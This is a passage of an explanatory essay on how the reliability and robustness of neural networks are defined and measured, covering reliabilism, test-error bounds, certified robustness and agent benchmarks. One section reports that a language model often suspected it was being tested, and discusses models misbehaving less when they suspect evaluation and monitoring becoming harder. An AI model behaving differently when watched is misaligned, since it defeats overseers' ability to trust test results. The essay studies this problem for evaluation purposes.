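The verdicts also depend on how one measures the distance between cases. Adding a constant to every pixel brightens an image, which counts as a small change only if the measure ignores overall brightness. Schuster and Boge state that they assume such a measure when they call the result a violation.

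A method can easily be stable without being sensitive. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would give similar explanations for similar cases, and a second method that did the same would agree with it perfectly. Both would be worthless, and only the requirement that different cases get distinct explanations rules them out. A method that is stable but not sensitive could also hide a network's weaknesses. If the method gave the same map for the panda that GoogLeNet labelled correctly and for the altered picture that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon, nobody could tell from the maps that the network's answer had changed.

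The versions for whole networks are needed too. A method that simply traced the outlines in a picture would give similar tracings for similar pictures and usually different tracings for different ones, and two such methods would agree. But the tracing would be the same for every network, so it could not explain any of them. Comparing the method's results for a trained network and an untrained one would reveal this fault.

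Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, so a method that passes every test may still be wrong. The studies they cite show only that failing a requirement is a reason to distrust a method. To learn how much to trust a method that passes, researchers would have to try it on networks whose correct explanation they already know.

The sensitivity requirement applies to networks as well as explanations. A model that always answers "yes" fails it, and an anomaly detector has to react to some very small differences. A good test of a pneumonia network would therefore include pairs of X-rays that differ only in signs of the disease, as well as pairs that differ only in the hospital's markings.

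## Reliability as grounds for relying on a network

A doctor who acts on a network's answer about a patient needs a reason to believe that answer. Many philosophers say reliability provides this reason, because a person is justified in depending on a network that tends to give true outputs. This sense of reliability is broader than Tamir and Shech's, which is success on further cases of the same task, because it covers whatever cases people use the network for.

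### Reliabilism and the generality problem

The idea goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises it, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true outputs in the relevant circumstances. The believer does not need to understand the process. People who know nothing about the retina are justified in believing there is a chair in front of them, because eyesight in good light is nearly always right.

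But a success rate belongs to a type of process, and the process behind any single belief belongs to many types. Suppose a network screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and flags 54 of those 60 along with 900 healthy women. A doctor sees that it has flagged a certain woman and concludes that she has cancer. If the type is "believing the network's verdict", the success rate is 90.9%, because the verdict is right for 9,094 of the 10,000 women. If it is "believing the network when it flags someone", the rate is 5.7%, because 54 of the 954 flagged women have cancer. If it is "believing the network about this particular image", the rate is either 100% or 0%, because a network with frozen weights gives the same image the same verdict every time.

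The generality problem is that reliabilists have to say which type counts. The broadest description would justify the doctor in believing that every flagged woman has cancer. The narrowest would make a belief justified exactly when it is true.

In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson examine a candidate solution by James Beebe that Goldman had highlighted as interesting. One statistical rule is to keep adding details to the description as long as they change the success rate. This rightly separates the women the network flags from those it clears. But with a fixed network, it is hard to find a stopping point. The make of the machine, the woman's age and the brightness of the image may each change the rate, and details can be added until the description fits only one image.

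Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, also argues that narrower types will not solve the problem. He considers someone who believes the outputs of an AI system that is reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs, and he proposes to measure reliability over a restricted range. According to Grote and colleagues, a measure of similarity fixes this range, which must be large enough to ensure that the link between input and output is not accidental. A restricted range fits the way people use networks, since a doctor with a chest X-ray does not care how the network would handle random noise. But whether a network counts as reliable then depends on how similarity is measured. For example, images from before and after the software update in Grampian look alike to a radiologist, but Mia scored them differently.

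### What threatens reliability

Grote and colleagues group the threats to a network's reliability by the stage at which they arise. In development, no widely accepted theory explains when deep networks generalise well. In deployment, conditions may change, sometimes because the network is being used, and people may tamper with the inputs. Further threats arise in the social setting, where people must combine the network's output with other evidence. A clinician or judge has often formed a view independently of the network and must decide how much weight to give its output, much as people do when a colleague disagrees with them.

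A reliable doctor who uses a reliable network can still make worse decisions than she would alone. Suppose that the doctor is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the network in 92%, and that their errors are independent. They will both be right in 82.8% of cases and disagree in 16.4%. The doctor's final decisions could therefore be right anywhere between 82.8% and 99.2% of the time, depending on which answer she chooses when they disagree. The network's test error does not indicate where in that range she will fall. Genin and Grote argued in 2021 that standard machine-learning tests cannot settle whether a network helps clinicians decide more reliably. Ideally, researchers would run randomised trials, but these raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

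For statistics, Grote and colleagues use "reliability" in a narrow sense, to mean accuracy on data from the same source, which does not include robustness. But they also count changed conditions among the threats to reliability, which makes sense only if reliability covers the cases people meet under those conditions. In this wider sense, reliability includes robustness. Goldman's definition also suggests the wider sense, because the relevant circumstances are presumably those in which somebody relies on the network.

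Robustness, as Freiesleben and Grote define it, differs from reliability in the reliabilist sense, which requires a high success rate where people use the network, whatever its success rate elsewhere. If the tolerance is a drop of five percentage points, a network whose accuracy falls from 99% to 92% in a new hospital is not robust, but it may be reliable enough to act on. A network that does badly everywhere can still be robust.

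Grote and colleagues describe an argument by Vandenburgh that accuracy, even with a guarantee, is not enough for knowledge. The network must also respond to the right features and predict accurately in situations that might have arisen but did not. A network that recognised pneumonia by the hospital's markings could be right about all of this week's patients, but it would have been wrong about some of them if they had gone to another hospital.

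### What a test can guarantee

Statistics can provide a firm guarantee about one part of reliability. Take a classifier that nobody will change, and test it on $n$ independent cases from a single source. Let $\hat{R}$ be the share it gets wrong in the test and $R$ its true error rate on that source. Hoeffding's inequality, which Grote and colleagues name as an example of the results behind such guarantees, states that

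$$P\left(|\hat{R} - R| > e\right) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2).$$

With 10,000 cases and $e = 0.02$, the right-hand side is $2\exp(-8)$, or about 0.0007, so the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand. With 1,000 cases the bound is 0.90, which is too high to be useful. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate.

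The inequality holds for any kind of classifier, from a rule with one adjustable number to a network with a billion, whether or not anybody understands how it works. But the guarantee is probabilistic and applies before the test cases are drawn, so an unrepresentative draw can still give a misleading result, although this seldom happens when $n$ is large.

The guarantee also holds only if nobody used the test cases to choose the classifier. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of the measurements is off by more than two percentage points is at most 1,000 times the earlier figure, or 0.67. Doubling the number of test cases lowers this bound to about 0.0002. Grote and colleagues describe similar guarantees that cover every function a training procedure might choose. These guarantees weaken as the range of functions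 grows richer, and for deep networks the range is so rich that the training data alone give no useful guarantee.

All of this applies only to data from the same source. If most of the test images come from machine A, a low error rate is weak evidence that the network will be reliable at a hospital that has only machine B, however large the test is.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

A person who relies on a network in a new setting needs more than a test score, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* (2018) to explain why people are right to trust computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow in full. They discuss four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.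 In 2021 Durán and Jongsma applied the view to medical AI, where it implies that doctors can trust a well-tested network without seeing how it reaches its answers.

Durán's later chapter, *Beyond transparency* (2025), defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán calls the supports for reliability "reliability indicators". They all lie outside the algorithm, and include formal methods, performance metrics, the skills of experts and the research culture in which people build and maintain the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes another indicator, complementarity, which means that people and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

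The argument for this view is that people can learn a network's success rate from its outputs without knowing how the network produced them. Looking inside the network is risky because explanation methods are often inconsistent and, as Grote and colleagues note, attackers can fool the leading ones. A doctor who uses an explanation method to check a network therefore has to check the method as well.

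Mia's failure in Grampian supports computational reliabilism because researchers diagnosed the problem by comparing recall rates, without having to interpret Mia's weights. The case is also a warning, because validation and robustness analysis had both looked good in the maker's earlier evaluation.

The case also exposes a weakness in Durán's definition. At its preset threshold, Mia would have cleared 52.3% of the women, very few of whom can have had cancer. It would therefore have been right slightly more than half the time, which counts as reliable if "most of the time" is read literally. The success rate that justifies belief has to depend on what people will do with the output. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* more cautiously says that reliability gives a person defeasible reasons to use an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.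 This fits the Grampian case, where the maker's evaluation gave the clinic some reason to rely on Mia and the local recall rates overturned it.

Grote and colleagues object that two of the four supports, a history of implementation and the trust of experts, presuppose a field with settled standards. Networks often unsettle those standards. Lawyers disagree, for example, about how much a judge should rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk, so telling the judge to use it as experts do gives no guidance. Computational reliabilism may then assume what it was supposed to provide, a way of telling how much a network's output is worth. The objection is strongest where a network is new to its field. Experts in breast screening do have standards to apply, because human readers' recall rates are long established and later tests show who had cancer.

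Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, describes computational reliabilism as an attempt to get around opacity, justify beliefs about the reliability of computational methods, and so reassure people that trust in these methods is possible. But justifying a method may not reassure people. Krishnan, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, thinks that people can justify using a network without knowing its inner logic, but that the public often wants to know that logic before trusting the network.

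Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty for any view based on success rates. An algorithm may make errors that are too rare to affect its success rate but so serious that people would stop calling it reliable. Durán answered with conditions designed to prevent such errors. Prevention is needed because an ordinary test can easily miss them. If a network makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 10,000, a test on 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such mistake. If that mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, it contributes ten times as much expected harm as ordinary mistakes made in 1% of cases.

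### Whether statistics can be enough

Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that no success rate is enough to warrant trust in a model. He reasons that infinitely many models fit any given set of data and that, whatever the prediction, some of these models make it. The data give no basis for choosing between them, so every estimate of error rests on assumptions that the data do not fully justify.

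Established sciences can assess a model's reliability because their models are simple. These models make few assumptions, and the same assumptions work for a great many phenomena. To assess reliability, Scorzato says, scientists first settle which rival models deserve consideration and then calculate how uncertain the prediction is given those rivals. They can usually agree on the rivals when the models are simple. A neural network's outputs may depend on its starting weights and other details of its training, and nobody knows which details matter, so all of them count among its assumptions. The network then has far too many rivals to identify, which makes the uncertainty hard even to define.

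Scorzato uses "interpretability" to mean how simple these assumptions are. Interpretability in this sense does not require people to follow every step of a calculation. Physicists cannot follow the millions of operations in a simulation, but they can examine the few equations that determine all of them.

A critic might reply that simplicity depends on the language one uses. For a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, one could define a quantity that gives the network's classification on a scale from 0 (certainly a cat) to 1 (certainly a dog). Described in these terms, the whole network has a single parameter, a threshold of ½. Scorzato answers that the terms of a scientific description must be measurable. Adversarial examples show that this quantity is not measurable, because two pictures that no person can tell apart may have values near 0 and near 1. He claims only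 that this easy description fails, not that he has proved that no short and measurable one exists.

When a simple model depends on a few measurable features, its users can state the range in which it applies and withhold predictions outside it. Users of a network have no short list of features to check. They also can't rely on the network's confidence scores, which are often above 99% for adversarial examples that it misclassifies.

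The inequality for test error is a partial reply to Scorzato, because it requires no list of rival models. It does assume that the cases come from one source, but whether that assumption about the world is true doesn't depend on how simple the classifier is. Scorzato's own example of Newton's laws shows that simplicity guarantees little. The laws passed more than two centuries of tests before physicists discovered that they do not always hold. He accepts that nobody can define the scope of any model in a future-proof way. His claim that interpretability is a precondition for assessing reliability therefore seems too strong. His more careful claim, that an assessment becomes less plausible as a model becomes harder to interpret, is easier to defend, because people who know what a model depends on can better guess where it will fail.

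Assessing a network's reliability matters less when someone can check its outputs. Scorzato agrees that nobody needs to assess the reliability of a network that suggests candidate drugs if a laboratory then tests them. But a safety system that acts in real time leaves no opportunity to check its outputs. Checking outputs also does not reveal how many relevant cases the network missed, which a company searching its records for breaches of the law would need to know.

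### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022) thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that the justification must be of a new kind. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, he argues that trusting a network differs from both trusting an instrument, such as a thermometer, and trusting a colleague.

He first rejects the idea that past success is enough to justify relying on a network. The record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody knows how many attempts have failed. A particular network's test record is better evidence, but networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. Many real-world quantities also have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve, so a network may keep encountering unusual cases that its test did not include.

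When each answer counts simply as right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of cases, even a fat-tailed one, as long as the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. Rare kinds of case may together make up a large share of the cases in use, but then they make up a similar share of a large test. Fat tails are a bigger problem when some mistakes do far more harm than others, because a few cases that the test missed may then account for most of the harm.

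Duede distinguishes instruments that work through a physical process from those that carry out a procedure based on theory. A Geiger counter is of the first kind. It detects the cascade of electrons set off when radiation passes through a gas. People can trust such an instrument without understanding it. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes even though seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified. A computer simulation is of the second kind, and scientists trust it because they know which mathematical principles its procedure uses and when those principles apply.

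In Duede's view, a network fits neither description. Its output comes from a learned function, not from a physical process that directly connects the output to what it describes. People can read off the function's arithmetic but cannot state the principles behind it or the conditions under which those principles hold. Grote and colleagues mention Sullivan's contrary view that people can assess machine-learning models much as they assess simulations or deliberately simplified "toy" models.

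Telescopes are a harder case for Duede than simulations. He allows that users may rely on an opaque physical instrument once careful testing has established the limits within which it works. One could treat a network with frozen weights the same way, since its calculation is as fixed as the expansion of mercury. But testing a network reveals less about untested cases than testing a thermometer does. A thermometer that is right at 10 and 20 degrees will almost certainly be right at 15, because mercury expands smoothly, whereas a network that is right about two similar X-rays may be wrong about a third that lies between them. If researchers could show that a network had local stability throughout its range of use, each correct answer in a test would be good evidence that the network is right about similar cases, and Duede's contrast between instruments and networks would be much weaker.

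The justification for relying on an expert depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because a proof exists that somebody can check. Duede grants for the sake of argument that a network has reasons for its outputs, but argues that nobody could evaluate them. Saliency maps and similar methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed, but scientists do not assess a colleague's argument by estimating how the colleague would have answered a different question.

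One reply to Duede is that his argument holds networks to a higher standard than people. Grote and colleagues point to a debate over whether human reasoning is less opaque than a network's. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly what made an image look suspicious, and hospitals rely on her partly because of her record. Duede can answer that scientific claims, unlike quick judgements of images, must come with evidence that others can examine. His argument is therefore more convincing for a network whose output a scientist publishes as a finding than for one that reads mammograms beside a radiologist.

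Duede says less about what the new kind of justification would be. He points to research in which people experiment on networks as scientists experiment on nature, but Grote and colleagues complain that he does not develop the idea beyond the need for better interpretability tools. One candidate they suggest is mechanistic interpretability, which uses methods from neuroscience to find the mechanisms inside a network that contribute to its decisions. If people knew the mechanisms, they could judge whether the process was reliable, but Grote and colleagues warn that this research is still at an early stage.

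### Models that suspect a test

Inferring a network's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests assumes that being tested does not change how it behaves. This assumption is safe for an image classifier with frozen weights, which gives an image the same score in a laboratory and in a clinic. It is less safe for a language model that works through long tasks, because those tasks may contain signs that they are tests.

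The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before their release and describes its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $a$ when it suspects a test and at rate $b$ when it does not, and that it suspects a test in a share $s$ of cases. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

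$$sa + (1-s)b.$$

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in $a = 1\%$ of runs when it suspects a test and in $b = 10\%$ when it does not. If it suspects a test in $s = 96\%$ of test runs, the tests will find misbehaviour in 1.36% of runs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of cases in ordinary use, the rate there is 9.55%. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.36% more precisely. The model's suspicion creates a distribution shift between test and use, which Hoeffding's inequality does not cover.

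A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, though. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the suspicion does not make the test less informative. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 has it. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its own audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure measures something different from AISI's 96%, on different tests, and does not show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

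A suspicion rate of 96% makes the obvious comparison, between runs with and without suspicion, difficult, because only about 40 of every 1,000 runs would be free of suspicion. With 40 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimated rate only to within about 21 percentage points at 95% confidence. The runs without suspicion might also involve unusual tasks, which would make the comparison unfair.

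This difficulty strengthens the case for looking inside networks. A model that always behaves well would have a perfect test record, but so would one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Anthropic's 43% came from interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal states and can provide evidence that the test record cannot. A computational reliabilist could reply that the record in actual use is also external evidence, and that suspicion of a test should distort it less. But misbehaviour in use enters the record only if somebody notices it, and noticing it is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

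## How the criteria are measured

To measure reliability or robustness, researchers change something about a network's situation and count how often something else still holds. The simplest measure compares the network's error on the training data with its error on new cases from the same source, which is enough to detect underfitting and overfitting. The other measures need repeated runs, or inputs that someone has altered or collected elsewhere. Their names are confusing because engineers use "robustness" for much of what King calls reliability.

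### Accuracy under the worst small change

An ordinary test counts a case as correct if the network gives the right answer to the input as it stands. Worst-case accuracy counts the case only if the network also gives the right answer to every other input within a distance $r$. For $n$ test cases $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|\le r\right],$$

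where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and changes no larger than $r$ can spoil 30 of those answers, then $A(r)$ is 60%.

A network's measured robustness depends on how one measures the size of a change to an image. One common measure, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, changing one value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1 by either measure. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps is a change of about 0.03 by $\ell_\infty$ but about 12 by $\ell_2$. A network can withstand one of these changes and not the other.

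Researchers can't check every $x'$, so they use an attack, a procedure that searches for a damaging one. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever it has moved further than $r$ from the original. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran this attack for 1,000 steps.

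A successful attack proves that the network fails on that case, but a stronger attack might succeed where another has failed, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on $A(r)$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most of the training methods that had seemed to protect networks.

### A guaranteed radius

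A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the network's answer. Exact methods determine whether such a change exists, but in 2019 none of them worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Other methods either certify an input or give no result, and they may give no result even when the network is stable around that input.

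Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which works with a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier $g$ from the network $f$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies, adds random noise to each one, runs $f$ on all of them and gives the most common answer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer of $g$ cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

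$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(F(p_A) - F(p_B)\right),$$

where $F$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This $R$ is the certified radius. For example, $F(0.9)$ is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of draws, and $F(0.1)$ is −1.28. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. We know only that $f$ gives answer A to 90% of the original cloud. The worst $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, so the movement carries as many copies as possible out of class A. For this $f$, with $s = 0.5$, a movement of 0.3 reduces the share of A answers to 75%, and a movement of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the most common answer could change. Any other $f$ that gives answer A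 to 90% of the original cloud keeps at least as many A answers after the same movement.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when $s$ is 0.5. With 100,000 matching copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest achievable radius at around $4s$.

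Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at this radius | Noise $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
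| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 is small. It allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each.

The certificate applies to $g$, not to the original network, which may be as unstable as before. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$ and run the network many times for each image. The certified radius can also be smaller than the true one, the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that a classifier is unstable. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) notes that directly maximising the true radius of a deep network is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

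A large certified radius is no evidence that a classifier is accurate, because a model that always answers "yes" has $p_A = 1$ and an infinite radius. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, raising the noise from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius of correctly labelled images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier labelled fewer images correctly. Certified accuracy is the better figure to report because it accounts for both the radius and the number of correct labels.

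Cohen and colleagues call all of this robustness. It is also the most exact version available of "similar outputs for similar inputs", which is half of King's definition of reliability. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the prediction is the target, the pixels are the modifier, the changes within the radius are the domain, and the tolerance is zero.

### Damaged images and data from the field

A corrupted-image benchmark measures how accurately a network classifies images with common kinds of damage, such as blur and fog. A program damages the images in an ordinary test set in several ways and at several strengths, while keeping the correct labels. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. The benchmark gives an accuracy for each kind and strength, and usually an average over all of them. Nobody chooses the damage to fool a particular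 network, so a good score does not show that the network would withstand an attack.

The program controls exactly what changes, which helps researchers find the cause of a failure. Carvalho and colleagues similarly made test sets of coloured handwritten digits that differed from a single training set in one to five of these features: texture, hue, lightness, position and scale.

Field-data benchmarks use cases from different real sources. As Carvalho and colleagues describe, the WILDS benchmark covers changes of time, place and image quality, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A developer might train a network on three of the PACS styles and test it on the fourth. Field data are closer to what a network encounters in use, but real sources differ in many ways at once, so a fall in accuracy does not show what went wrong, as in DeGrave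 and colleagues' comparison of COVID-19 datasets.

With either kind of benchmark, researchers can report the accuracy after the shift or the size of the drop. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 70% to 68%. The second is more robust in Freiesleben and Grote's sense if the tolerance is five points, but a hospital should usually choose the first because it is more accurate on the shifted data.

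Performance on field data measures robustness in King's sense if "beyond the training and test data" means beyond their source. It also measures robustness in one of Tamir and Shech's senses, success on data from a different distribution. A lightly blurred photograph is a less clear case because it is also similar to the original, and King's definition of reliability covers similar inputs.

### Posterior agreement

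Carvalho and colleagues object to using accuracy as a measure of robustness. They want a measure that never rises as the shift gets stronger and that distinguishes models only by their response to the shift. Accuracy fails the second requirement because it also depends on how well a model performed before the shift. For example, they call both a perfect classifier and one that always gives the same answer robust by definition, although the two have different accuracies. Accuracy also doesn't take confidence into account, so it would stay the same if a model's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 51%.

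Their alternative, posterior agreement, needs two versions of each test case, an original and an altered one, but no correct answers. The network gives each of the $K$ classes a score $z_k$, and the method turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

A large $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the class with the highest score, and a small $\beta$ spreads it out. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for the original version of case $i$, and $p'_{ik}$ is the probability for the altered version, then the posterior agreement over $N$ cases is

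$$PA = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(K\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,p'_{ik}\right).$$

The inner sum is large when both versions put their probability on the same class. $\beta$ is the same for every case and is set to the value that gives the greatest agreement. The result lies between 0 and $\ln K$.

For a two-class network that is equally confident in all its answers, the agreement is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if the alteration changes none of them, 0.37 if it flips 10% of them, and 0 if it flips half. A model that always answers "yes" also gets the maximum of 0.69, because its answers never change.

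Carvalho and colleagues compared posterior agreement with the accuracy-based attack failure rate on six image classifiers, five of which had some defence against attacks. They concluded that the attack failure rate overrated the undefended network, especially when the attack had altered few images. That network was about as confident in its wrong answers after the attack as it had been in its right answers before, and it scored low on posterior agreement. On ImageNet the two measures ranked the defences in the same order, but posterior agreement did so as soon as the attack had altered any images, while the attack failure rate did so only once about 80% of them had been altered.

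Whether the attack failure rate overrated the undefended network depends on how people use the network's output. Confident mistakes are worse for a doctor who reads the confidence score than for a program that uses only the answer. Posterior agreement has a narrower use than accuracy because it is defined to compare two versions of the same case. A program can easily make a second version by blurring an image, but a second hospital with different patients can't provide one. Posterior agreement also lowers a network's score for changing its answer, even when the alteration should have changed the answer.

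The measure fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition when predictions are the target, and under both, a constant model is robust. The measure does not fit King's definition, because a constant model's predictions can be wrong on new data.

### Repeated runs and rewordings

A language model, unlike an image classifier with frozen weights, may answer the same question differently on each run. It often picks its words partly at random, and even without that randomness, rounding and server load can change the result. This matters most for agents, which use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, because each step is another chance for runs to diverge.

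Researchers call the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed "pass^k", and the chance that at least one succeeds "pass@k". If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs, its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 43%, and its pass@8 is above 99.999%. Pass@k is useful to someone who can check the results and keep a good one, but an airline whose agent handles refunds without supervision needs to know pass^k.

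An average success rate of 90% cannot distinguish this agent from one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. But the second agent passes all eight runs on 90% of its tasks, and its failures are easier to manage because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as outcome consistency. If $q$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score is

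$$c = (2q-1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the rest and 0.04 if two do. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks would come out the same way every time by luck.

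Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness by giving the agent paraphrases of the original instructions, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The score is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1. This ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and rewording makes it fail ten of those but solve ten others, the ratio is still 1 even though 20 results have changed. Comparing results task by task would reveal the changes, but some of them might have happened anyway on a second run with the same wording. The comparison therefore also requires knowing how much results vary between runs with the same wording.

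### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to separate the consistency of agents from their robustness. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

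To measure consistency, they ran each task five times under the same conditions and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used. To measure robustness, they used five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of the data and tools, for instance by changing how dates were written. Each robustness score is the share of the original accuracy that the agent kept.

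Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, and the scores below come from its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *Benchmark: GAIA*:

| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Accuracy kept after rewording | Accuracy kept with tool failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
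| GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| The least accurate agent on GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy when conditions changed, but its outcomes varied a lot across runs under the same conditions. The least accurate agent had one of the highest outcome consistencies because it nearly always failed the same tasks. The 15 models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy on GAIA after rewording, and 14 of them kept at least 95% when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical faults better than rewording.

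The overall "reliability" score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The average excludes accuracy, so one agent on GAIA has a reliability of 0.82 with an accuracy of 25.7%, while GPT-5.5 has 0.79 with 62.8%. The first agent is not reliable on these tasks in the reliabilist sense, where a reliable process tends to give true outputs.

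The consistency scores in the first published version were too low, because the formula gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The team later corrected them. It also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file and from copies of the benchmark on the web, and it blocked access to both before the final tests. The τ-bench scores are still imprecise, because each task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The consistency scores may also overstate how consistent the agents are, because the team turned off random word choice where it could.

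*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists consistency and robustness as separate dimensions of reliability. It adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory.

### Definitions in the standards

Rabanser and colleagues' use of "reliability" as the broader term has a precedent in engineering standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the definitions of both words in its AI Risk Management Framework from a vocabulary by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST treats "generalizability" as another word for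 robustness. It also extends robustness to unanticipated uses, where a system should at least keep potential harm to people low.

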